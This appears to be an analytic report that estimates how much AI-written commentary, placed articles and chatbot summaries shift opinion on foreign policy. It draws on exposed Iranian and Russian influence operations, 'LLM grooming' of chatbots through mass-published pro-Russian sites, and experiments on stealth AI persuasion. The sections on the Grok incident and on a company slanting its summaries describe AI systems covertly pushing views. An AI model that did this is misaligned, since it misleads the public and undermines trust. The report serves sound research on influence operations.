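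The summaries contained only information that was also in the results on the page, so these effects came from emphasis and convenience. The effect on attitudes, 7.5 to 8 points, is large for a 100-word summary, since it is within the range for a whole op-ed. The effects on policy support are more relevant to an estimate about foreign policy, and they average only 4 points.

Participants hadn't chosen to search for the subject, couldn't click on any of the results, and answered questions immediately afterwards. The summaries were deliberately one-sided, whereas a real summary about a war would probably mention more than one side. The benefits-only summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the subject. This suggests that summaries could matter more for an obscure foreign dispute than for a famous one, although the experiment didn't cover foreign affairs.

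### Pro-Russian claims in chatbot answers

A propagandist can't normally choose what a search engine puts in its summaries, but could try to fill the web with material for it to summarise. Many people suspect the Pravda network of doing this. The network has about 150 pro-Russian websites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which the AI Incident Database republished.

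Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. They therefore don't strictly count as automated commentary. They have very few human readers for so much text. According to The Decoder, the network published almost 10,000 articles a day, while one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the main aim was probably to influence AI models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

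Automated commentary could affect chatbot answers if a developer includes the articles in a model's training data, or if a chatbot finds them when it searches the web. False claims in training data could affect a model's answers for as long as people use the model, while those in search results affect only the answers for which the chatbot retrieves them, and the company running the chatbot can block the sites.

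In March 2025, NewsGuard published a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester in England and Bern in Switzerland. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues argue that such references mostly appear in "data voids", where reliable sources have published so little on a subject that a chatbot's search may find only the sites that invented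 the claim.

The two results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. NewsGuard asked about stories the network was known to have spread, which makes a high rate more likely. Timing may also have played a part, because once a rumour becomes well known, fact-checkers publish articles that chatbots can draw on. The UTS article reports a later test of two of NewsGuard's prompts, in which both ChatGPT and Copilot called the stories false. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it is consistent with the timing explanation.

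Data voids don't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can fill one on purpose. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread from fringe outlets across the web until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it. The disagreement is about how often this happens to ordinary users, which neither test measured. Both tests put questions about Kremlin-linked claims, which most people never ask, to chatbots that companies have since updated or replaced.

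Chatbots are most likely to repeat propaganda on subjects that few people write about, but few people ask about those subjects either. The first hours of a crisis could be an exception, because millions of people may then ask about a place that reliable sources have barely covered.

The tests also counted only false claims. Accurate but one-sided commentary could slant a chatbot's answers without being counted, and the search-summary experiment shows that emphasis alone can change attitudes. These studies did not measure how much published commentary can slant an answer in this way.

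### What can go into the formula

| Route | How to treat it in an estimate |
|---|---|
| An established outlet publishes or repeats the commentary | Add the readers of that piece to r, leaving out anyone already counted |
| A chatbot or search summary repeats it | Calculate a separate r and b, then add the result |
| An issue seems more important | Estimate it separately, as a share of people who name the issue |
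| People discuss the issue more | Describe it |
| Officials read the commentary or receive automated letters | Describe who received it, what they were deciding and how close the decision was |

For chatbots, r is the share of the public who ask about the subject multiplied by the share of answers that repeat the commentary's claims. Suppose 1% of adults ask a chatbot about a border dispute in a given month, and 5% of the answers repeat the claims. Then r is 0.05%. If b is 4 points, the average effect on policy support in the search-summary experiment, average opinion shifts by 0.002 points before any reduction for decay or opposing arguments. If 33% of the answers repeat the claims, the shift is 0.013 points, about the same as from a very successful op-ed that reaches 0.2% of adults and moves them 6 points. The 1% is illustrative, and both repetition rates are probably too high for ordinary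 questions about the dispute.

Changes in how important people think an issue is must be kept separate from changes in their opinions on it, because the two are measured in different units. If an extra 3% of people name a war as the country's main problem, that doesn't mean support for sending weapons has shifted by 3 points. Some of those people may have become more worried that their country will send weapons.

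The formula can't yet include the effect of extra discussion, because none of these studies measured how much one social media post changes the opinions of the people who see it. The 2.3-point shift that King and colleagues found was in what people said publicly, so adding it to the formula's result would count people who already agreed with the articles as persuaded by them.

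## Checking the estimate against exposed campaigns

AI companies look for covert influence operations among their users, and some publish what they find. Their reports allow a partial check on the formula. They describe how far an operation's material spread and which parts of the work AI did, but they contain almost no evidence on whether anyone changed their mind.

### Seven invented journalists

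The operation in Iran that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines" comes closest to what people fear from automated commentary, because its articles appeared in outlets with real readers. The nearly 100 articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Mina (2026) reports in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that output rose in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States.

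The deception lay mainly in the invented authors, although a headline in The Jerusalem Post (2026) called the articles "hoaxes". The arguments were often nuanced and not always hostile to Israel, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles on news sites* (2026). One article criticised the Israeli minister Itamar Ben Gvir but supported Israel's security. Others discussed the drafting of ultra-Orthodox men into Israel's army, or whether Jared Kushner's business ties in the Gulf influenced American policy on Iran. Mina points out that such an article can make a legitimate criticism while hiding who prepared it. When it does, fact-checkers have little to correct.

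Op-eds mostly change views on their own subjects, so covering many subjects limits a campaign's effect on any one opinion. An estimate for one subject should count only the articles about it.

Reports differ on how many outlets ran the articles. The Straits Times quotes OpenAI as saying "roughly a dozen online outlets around the world". The Washington Post reported at least 20, also citing OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Republication may explain the difference. OpenAI counted articles "published or syndicated", and one column can appear in several papers, so a count of every site that carried a copy would be higher. The Post may also have found more outlets itself. OpenAI's quoted wording is safer to use, although press reports together already name 11 outlets. Newsroom America describes the outlets as American, but one of the main ones, Middle East Monitor,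 is based in London.

Using 12 or 20 hardly changes an estimate of readership, because the outlets differed so much in size. Middle East Monitor alone published at least 21 of the articles, under four of the invented names, and i24NEWS puts its Facebook following at nearly 2 million. The Port St. Joe Star, by contrast, is a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, according to Sizov (2026), which appears to be a Ukrainian translation of the Post's story.

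These figures count followers and residents, and press reports don't include a count of the articles' readers. If, for illustration, 1% of Middle East Monitor's Facebook followers opened a typical article, that would be 20,000 readers spread over many countries.

The operators also posted comments on social media in English and Persian. Some comments promoted the operators' own articles, and others attacked Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found few likes, views or replies. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI concluded that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did across the Iranian and Russian campaigns it examined.

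### What the Iranian articles added

Middle East Monitor presents itself as supporting the Palestinian cause. Without the invented authors, it would probably have filled the space with similar criticism of American and Israeli policy, so s is likely to be high for its 21 articles.

The Florida weekly is the opposite case. Its column came from PeaceVoice, a small liberal group. The publisher, David Adlerstein, told the Post that the paper usually turns down PeaceVoice columns because the area is strongly Republican. He accepted this one because he found it thoughtful and it did not attack Donald Trump sharply. The paper's readers might otherwise have seen nothing like it, which makes s low, but the paper had very few readers.

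It is less clear how much the operation depended on AI. OpenAI compared the invented journalists to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious writer whom a Russian campaign created by 2017, long before ChatGPT. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did more than save the Iranians time. Linvill thinks they would have struggled much more a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. These views can both be right, since a well-funded Russian team could manage without AI in 2017 and a smaller Iranian contractor might not have. If an operator couldn't have written publishable articles without AI, its articles replace only what the editors would otherwise have run.

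The formula can show how many people would have had to read the articles for a poll to detect their effect. Two polls of 5,000 people each can just detect a 1-point shift in average opinion. With b at 6, m at 1, c at 0.5 and no substitution, each reader's opinion moves by 3 points, so a third of American adults would have had to read at least one article. That is nearly 90 million people, or almost 900,000 different readers for each of the 100 articles. The most successful op-eds in national newspapers reach about 500,000 people. So polls could not have detected the operation's effect on the American public even if every article had reached that many.

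### Two Russian research institutes

Two Russian operations that OpenAI exposed in August and October 2026 each used an institute that appeared independent. In both cases, AI wrote little of the research.

The International Burke Institute described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel and promoted an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favourably. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that people in Russia had used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising the institute's website. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the European Union and the German government.

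The articles on the website were not generated by OpenAI's models. The investigators checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The institute credited one paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Other texts looked like machine translations from a Slavic language. The operation therefore used AI to advertise commentary that was mostly stolen. The case also suggests that the price of text was not holding such operations back, since copying serious research costs even less than generating new text.

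The audience was small. Typical posts got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels had more, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. If all 12 had 20,000 followers, and every follower were a different real person in one of those countries, the total would be 240,000 people, or about 0.05% of the countries' adults. Only some of the channels mentioned the institute. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also judged the reach modest in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. It noted that the institute had disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings and that the institute's website was still publishing.

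The second institute, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Russian operators recruited people in the region to do its research, apparently without telling them who was in charge, and these employees produced most of its original content. OpenAI called the center the most complex false front it had disrupted in two and a half years.

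The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to fake leaked documents and to script audio recordings, but NPR reports that AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. Some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operation's greatest success was a hoax. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation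 it had found because a politician had responded in public, though none of these events required automated commentary.

OpenAI could trace the hoax because the operators had described it in their reports, but such reports are weak evidence of impact. The Russian operators claimed credit for some events they had not caused. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said that both the Russian and the Iranian campaign used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to exaggerate their effectiveness. The Iranian operation looked like the work of a commercial contractor, which would have had a motive to exaggerate its results to clients.

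### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI grades these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, some years before joining OpenAI. It has six categories, which run roughly as follows:

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no sign that real people passed it on |
| 2 | Several platforms without pickup by real people, or one platform with it |
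| 3 | Several platforms, with some pickup by real people |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Most operations that use AI have scored low. None of the first five that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, rose above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, published that August, described a network that used ChatGPT to write articles on American politics and world events for its own five websites, which posed as either progressive or conservative news outlets. OpenAI found no sign that people shared the articles.

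A year later, typical posts on X by the same network got 150 to 350 views and no likes, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that criticised American tariffs and did no better.

| Operation | What AI mainly produced | Audience found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
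| Iranian network, 2024 | Articles for its own sites, and comments | No sign of people sharing the articles | Low 2 |
| The same network, 2025 | Posts on X | 150 to 350 views for a typical post | 1 |
| Chinese posts on tariffs, 2026 | Comments and cartoons | Little or no response to most posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Posts advertising its website | Few views; 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Low 3 |
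| Bogus Bylines, 2026 | Revised articles and pitches to editors | Readers of about a dozen outlets, number unknown | 4 |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare. Both operations came from Iran and used ChatGPT for long articles about world affairs. The earlier one published on its own sites, while the later one published in outlets that already had readers. Better models may have helped the later operation get past editors, but the formula predicts the difference in audience, since an unknown site starts with an r close to zero.

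A high category doesn't mean that many people saw an operation's content. The Jerusalem Post explains that Bogus Bylines was rated category 4 because it placed articles in mainstream media, although i24NEWS describes most of the outlets as outside the mainstream. An article in a small weekly can put an operation in a higher category than a video that hundreds of thousands of people watch on one platform.

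The scale doesn't measure changes in opinion. A false claim can provoke an official response without persuading any voters, and an article that changes the minds of all its 500 readers could remain in Category 1. A move up a category therefore gives no value for b and only weak evidence about r. OpenAI makes this distinction in its report on the Chinese operations, saying that their significance does not lie in any apparent shift in public opinion.

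Grades can also depend on information that turns out to be false. OpenAI originally put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with other organisations. A later OpenAI report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), found that these partnerships were probably fictional. Videos with an AI newsreader on the operation's YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them.

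### Two studies that went beyond spread

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested whether exposure to a real campaign was associated with changes in opinion. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, they surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during 2016 and matched each user's answers to the posts that could have appeared in that user's feed.

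Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. If exposure was equally concentrated in that month, the other 99% of users averaged about 1.2 Russian posts a day (4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.99). Strong Republicans had the most exposure, and many of them already agreed with posts that favoured Trump.

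Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is evidence against a large effect on the typical user, but it does not rule out smaller ones. The study did not randomly assign exposure, and the most exposed 1% of the sample was only about 15 people. The material was mostly short posts by people pretending to be ordinary Americans. An op-ed probably has a larger b, so the study is a better guide to how exposure is distributed than to the effect of a full article.

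The closest equivalent for automated text is the study by Wack and colleagues of DC Weekly, the Russian-linked site. After the site adopted GPT-3, it published 2.4 times as much, covered a wider range of subjects and stayed about as persuasive. The study compared only one site before and after the change, and the operators may have altered other things at the same time. But it measured output and persuasiveness, which the Breakout Scale leaves out.

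The study didn't measure how many people the extra articles reached. Suppose the site had 5,000 American readers before the change, or 0.002% of adults, and its readership grew in proportion to its output, to 12,000. If the site shifted each reader's opinion by 3 points, its effect on average American opinion would have risen from 0.00006 to 0.00014 points. AI would have more than doubled the site's influence, but the effect would still be far too small for any poll to detect.

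### What exposed cases cannot show

The operations that investigators catch may be unusually bad ones, because operators who hide well or persuade people without attracting attention don't appear in reports. Linvill notes that the Russians' habit of using ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught, so more careful teams are probably missing from the record. The record is also biased in the other direction, because an operation with a large audience gives journalists and platforms more reason to investigate it.

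Exposure doesn't always end an operation either. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), one of the seven invented names, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The wider operation was still getting articles published in October.

Each company can see only how people use its own models. OpenAI could establish that ChatGPT had not written the Burke Institute's articles, but it couldn't see what people had done with other companies' software. Mina describes a separate investigation that Anthropic published in September 2026, which found Iran-related operations using Anthropic's model, Claude. Nobody has found evidence that these were part of the same campaign as the invented journalists. No company can see what operators do with an open model on their own computers. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online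 operations emphasises running Chinese models this way, so the Chinese cases in OpenAI's reports could be a small and unrepresentative share of China's operations.

Even so, an operation that shifts the opinion of a whole country is hard to hide, because an article with millions of readers is easy to find even if the operators conceal who wrote it. OpenAI had uncovered about 30 covert operations in two and a half years. Suppose that nine others went undetected for each of these, and that each of the 300 had reached a different 50,000 American adults. Together they would have reached 15 million people, or about 6% of adults. At 3 points per reader, average opinion would shift by less than 0.2 points, and only if Russian, Iranian and Chinese operators had all argued for the same position.

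That reasoning doesn't cover analyses written for a few officials, which don't show up in audience figures. Exposed cases are a poor guide to how common such analyses are, because the officials may never learn who wrote what they read.

Fact-checkers collect a different set of cases. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 items that the charity Full Fact had checked and that AI had, or might have, helped to make. People in Britain had seen them tens of millions of times. The researchers judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. They were judging potential harm, not measuring changes in opinion, but their findings are another reason not to treat view counts as a measure of influence. The collection also has gaps as evidence about editorials,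 because much of it was fake video and audio, and a collection of false claims would leave out an accurate but one-sided editorial, however many people it persuaded.

The largest gap is commentary that people publish openly. When an executive signs an op-ed drafted by ChatGPT, or a newspaper automates its own editorials, no company bans the account and nobody assigns the article a category. In the month that Semafor examined, three major American newspapers ran 50 guest pieces that Pangram flagged as wholly or partly AI-written. That is half as many as the Iranian operation placed in 15 months, and these papers have far more readers. Most of those pieces probably replaced similar human-written ones, but a list of covert operations can't be used to check that.

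## Worked estimates for three kinds of campaign

The earlier sections give a range for every factor, and the estimates below come mostly from multiplying those factors. They cover a covert campaign, a large news group and an AI company. Each estimate is the shift in average opinion on one foreign-policy question, in points on a 0–100 scale, in a country with as many adults as the United States (about 260 million). All three measure what one operator adds to a debate that would have happened anyway, so the central value of c is 0.5 rather than 0.4.

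### A hundred placed articles

The first case resembles the Iranian operation with the seven invented journalists. For a rough estimate, we might assume that 2% of adults read at least one of 100 articles, and that this moves each reader's opinion by 7 points. We might also assume that 40% of the effect remains after a month, that half of that remains once we account for people choosing what to read and seeing opposing messages, and that no similar articles would have appeared without the campaign. Average opinion among all adults would then shift by 0.02 × 7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.028 points.

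Most of these inputs are too generous. A reach of 2% means 5.2 million different readers, or 52,000 new ones for every article, but most of the outlets in the Iranian case were small. If Americans instead read each article 10,000 times, and the typical reader saw four articles, the campaign reached 250,000 people, or 0.1% of adults.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
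| r | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | Assumed |
| b | 3 | 5 | 7 | Measured for op-eds, lowered for unknown authors |
| m | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1 | Measured, except the high value |
| c | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Assumed, from conflicting experiments |
| s | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | Assumed |
| **Shift in points** | **0.000001** | **0.0005** | **0.08** | |

The low value of m suits people who read their article ten months ago, a realistic gap for a 15-month campaign. The central value of s lies between the values for an outlet that would have run similar criticism anyway and a conservative weekly that would not.

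If opinion is spread evenly along the scale, a shift of 0.0005 points means about 1,300 American adults changed sides. Even the shift in the high estimate is far too small for a poll to detect. That estimate also assumes that all 100 articles made the same argument, which the Iranian articles did not.

### A news group that automates its editorials

Suppose a large news group or state broadcaster has a model write all its commentary on a foreign war. With a reach of 30%, b = 7, m = 1.67 (for monthly readers), c = 0.5 and no substitution (s = 0), opinion shifts by 1.75 points. With s = 0.8, it shifts by 0.35 points.

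A dominant news group could plausibly reach the 30% of the public assumed here, but many of those people come for the sport or the weather. If a third of them read its commentary on the war, r is 10%. The central estimate of m should also be 1 rather than 1.67, because each editorial that repeats an argument probably adds less than the first one did.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
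| r | 3% | 10% | 30% | Assumed, but the group could measure it |
| b | 3 | 6 | 10 | Measured for op-eds on domestic subjects |
| m | 0.8 | 1 | 1.7 | Partly measured |
| c | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Assumed, from conflicting experiments |
| **Shift due to the editorial line** | **0.02** | **0.3** | **3.1** | |
| s | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Assumed |
| **Shift due to automation** | **0** | **0.03** | **0.6** | |

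The two results measure different things. The group's editorial line may well move national opinion by 0.3 points, but human columnists were already producing nine-tenths of that effect.

The gap is widest for a state broadcaster in a country without a free press. If it reaches 60% of the public, has covered the subject one-sidedly for years (m = 3) and faces almost no reply (c = 0.9), its commentary could shift opinion by nearly 10 points. But with s close to 1, automation might add nothing to that shift.

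Automation matters more if it lets an owner change the editorial line. Suppose the group's journalists oppose a war and refuse to write in favour of it, so the owner replaces them with a model that writes in support. Then s is −1, and the central estimate doubles to 0.6 points. But if the owner could easily have hired other writers, the owner's decision to support the war caused the shift, and the software only made it cheaper.

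### A company whose AI summarises the news

The third case is a company whose AI writes or summarises much of the commentary people see, in search results, news apps or a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* recounts how, in 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were too blatant to miss, but people might not notice a consistent slant in summaries of a war.

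| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1% | 10% | 60% | Assumed |
| b | 1 | 4 | 8 | Measured for search summaries about food and health |
| m | 0.4 | 1 | 1.7 | Assumed |
| c | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Assumed |
| s | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
| **Shift in points** | **0.0006** | **0.2** | **6.5** | |

The central estimate uses s = 0 because a slanted summary would replace a roughly neutral one. The low estimate uses s = 0.5 in case the articles being summarised already lean the same way.

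None of these inputs comes from a study of people reading slanted summaries about a foreign conflict for months. Reach is the hardest to estimate. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of 46 markets in which 7% of people used generative AI to get the latest news. That share has probably grown since, and it leaves out people who see a summary while searching for something else. Only the company would know how many people saw its summaries of a given war.

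The factors also depend on each other more than in the other two cases. A company that controls a news feed can decide who sees a summary, how often they see it and whether the rebuttal appears beside it, which affects r, m and c together. Multiplying their separate averages could therefore give an estimate that is much too low.

But a company can't raise b without risking r, because users may leave an assistant that argues harder. In the eight-week experiment with the stealth chatbot, people rated an openly persuasive conversation 1.55 standard deviations (SD) higher than a neutral one for "trying to persuade" them, and the stealth version 0.13 SD higher. The researchers also point out that outsiders could audit a chatbot's answers, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the text.

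The same experiment gives a rough check on the central estimate. Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot shifted the average opinion of everyone assigned to it by about 1 point. If a fifth of the public used such an assistant, national opinion would shift by about 0.2 points. This matches the central estimate partly by luck, because the fifth is as much of a guess as the 10% in the table. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, which counts against a high m.

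Commentary could also become interactive, with readers questioning an article and an AI defending it. The best estimate of b would then come from the experiments that compared AI with human experts in conversation, where AI shifted opinion by about 14 points on average. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which describes those experiments, also reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the donations were fractions of a pound and may be a poor guide to larger decisions. If 1% of the public had such a conversation about a war, average opinion would shift by 0.14 points before any fading or counter-messages.

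### Narrowing the ranges

The low and high results above assume that every factor is at its lowest or highest value at once, which is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. A more realistic high result comes from dividing each factor's high value by its central value, taking the logarithm of each ratio, and finding the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms. That square root, converted back from a logarithm, is the number to multiply the central estimate by.

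For the news group's editorial line, the four ratios are 3, 1.67, 1.7 and 1.2. Multiplying them gives about 10, which turns 0.3 points into 3.1. Combining them by this method gives 3.8 instead, so the high end is 1.1 points. The low end uses the same method with the ratios inverted.

| Case | Central | Every factor low or high | Likelier range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 placed articles | 0.0005 | 0.000001 to 0.08 | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
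| News group, editorial line | 0.3 | 0.02 to 3.1 | 0.07 to 1.1 |
| News group, automation only | 0.03 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 |
| AI company | 0.2 | 0.0006 to 6.5 | 0.01 to 1.6 |

The placed articles have the widest range relative to their central estimate, but every value in that range is close to zero. The AI company's range matters more because a shift at its top end could change policy. That top end may also be too low, since the errors in the factors behind it are probably correlated.

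### Which factor moves the answer most

Doubling any one of r, b, m and c doubles the result, but some of these factors are more uncertain than others. The table shows how many times larger the estimate becomes when one factor goes from its low value to its high value and the others stay the same.

| Factor | 100 placed articles | News group | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 200 | 10 | 60 |
| b | 2.3 | 3.3 | 8 |
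| m | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1 − s | 10 | from zero | 2 |

Reach has the largest effect on the estimate in all three cases, except when estimating what automation itself changed at the news group. Then s matters most, because the estimate is zero if s is 1.

Research on vaccine posts shows the same thing with real audience data. Jennifer Allen and her co-authors predicted how far each of 13,206 widely viewed Facebook links about vaccines would put people off vaccination, then combined the predictions with the number of users who saw each link. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view. But MIT Sloan reports an estimate that vaccine-sceptical content as a whole lowered people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged posts did. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that a single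 Chicago Tribune article about a doctor who died after a vaccination reached more than 50 million people, over a fifth of Facebook's American users, and got six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

If one placed article in the first case spread as widely as that article did, r would be about ten times the high value in the table. Most of the people it reached would see only the headline, so b would be well below 5, but the shift could still be hundreds of times the central estimate. Such articles are extremely rare, and an average over past campaigns would probably not include one.

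Better models are unlikely to change these estimates much by raising b alone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 720 messages from 24 models and found that each increase in size added less persuasiveness than the one before. Even if b rose from 6 to 8, the estimates would rise by only a third.

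Running the formula backwards is a quick way to test a claim of a large shift in opinion. Under the generous assumptions for the news group (b = 7, m = 1.67, c = 0.5 and no substitution), each reader's opinion moves by 5.8 points. To shift the national average by 5 points, the commentary would have to reach about 86% of the public (5 ÷ 5.8). With the central values, each reader's opinion moves by only 3 points, so the national average would shift by only 3 points even if everyone in the country read the commentary.

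### Counting the same thing twice

Each factor should be counted once, but many published results already include several of them. The eight-week chatbot experiment is the easiest to misuse, because its average effect of 0.034 SD already accounts for low exposure (0.068 × 0.51). Someone who mistakes 0.034 for the effect of one reading and multiplies it by 0.51 again gets 0.017, half the right answer. Multiplying by an m of 0.4 and a c of 0.5 as well gives 0.0035, a tenth of the right answer. The result already includes those two factors, because the participants had eight weeks of ordinary life in which to forget and to hear other opinions. The only factor still missing is the share of the public that uses the assistant.

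A similar error is to count decay twice when using a follow-up survey. In an experiment on immigration in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot moved people by 0.363 of a step on a five-point scale, or 9.1 points out of 100. Five weeks later, 0.206 of a step remained, or 5.2 points. An estimate can use 9.1 with an m of 0.57, or 5.2 with no further reduction for those five weeks. Using 5.2 with an m of 0.4 would leave only 2.1 points.

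Double counting can also make an estimate too high. The 11-point change on Merseyside already reflects years without the Sun's coverage, so using it as b and multiplying by an m of 3 for years of coverage gives an absurd 33 points. A reader who sees an op-ed and then a chatbot's summary of it can also be counted in two estimates of r, even though the summary may have told them nothing new.

| Starting figure | What it already includes | What is still missing |
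|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment, measured at once | b | r, m, c and s |
| Survey experiment, measured a month later | b and one month's decay | r, c and s |
| Field experiment, average over everyone assigned | r among participants, b, m and much of c | The share of the public in the participants' position |
| Comparison of places with and without an outlet | r, b, m and c | s, if the question is what automation changed |

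### Alarmed claims

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. That now looks right for text conversations, but his prediction concerns only b, not how many people will listen.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed warning in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026. They say AI offers the prospect of "manipulating beliefs and behaviors on a population-wide level". They describe swarms, which are large groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to how people respond. These accounts could enter many communities and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view.

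Schroeder and colleagues treat the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter, which mostly reached 1% of users, as an example of the limits of cost, speed and experimentation that AI can help to overcome. To reach the other 99%, the swarm would have to find and join new communities, because writing posts faster and more cheaply wouldn't bring them to those users. The article doesn't estimate how many more people the swarm would reach. If each person reached still moved by 3 points after the effect had faded and others had replied, the campaign would have to reach a third of the public to shift national opinion by 1 point.

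The missing step is therefore r, although the paper is more careful than its opening sentence suggests. It describes the routes to harm as conditional and predicts that platforms will step in if fake accounts start driving users away. Its main mechanism also differs from the one that op-ed experiments test. People may be swayed more by what they believe others think than by any argument, so b could be quite different for a fake majority. Other harms on the paper's list, such as mass harassment that drives journalists and politicians out of public life, don't depend on changing average opinion.

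### Dismissive claims

Simon and Altay argue the opposite about elections, and their strongest argument is about r. A false or misleading article has no effect unless someone sees it, attention is scarce, and most people get their news from a few sources they trust. They also have good evidence against a large m. One advertising campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political adverts over eight months and had minimal effect.

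The argument is much weaker for the second and third cases. It holds that machine-written content from untrusted sources shouldn't confuse anyone as long as trusted outlets keep using AI responsibly. That answers the worry about unknown websites, but it doesn't cover an owner who automates a trusted newspaper's editorials to change the positions they take.

Simon and Altay compare a chatbot's wrong answer to the mistakes people hear from friends and family every day without changing their politics much. But different people's friends make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a country, while a slant in one company's model pushes millions of people in the same direction. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information is available, as with an obscure foreign dispute.

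In an opinion piece, Simon wrote of the scenario in which persuasive AI skews election results, "It isn't even close." The piece gives reasons to expect a small effect, such as scarce attention and firm political views, but doesn't estimate its size. A shift of 0.2 points is consistent with all of these reasons and could still decide a very close vote. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) is more cautious, arguing that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. This argument fits a new website well, but a company that runs a popular chatbot or search engine already has people's attention.

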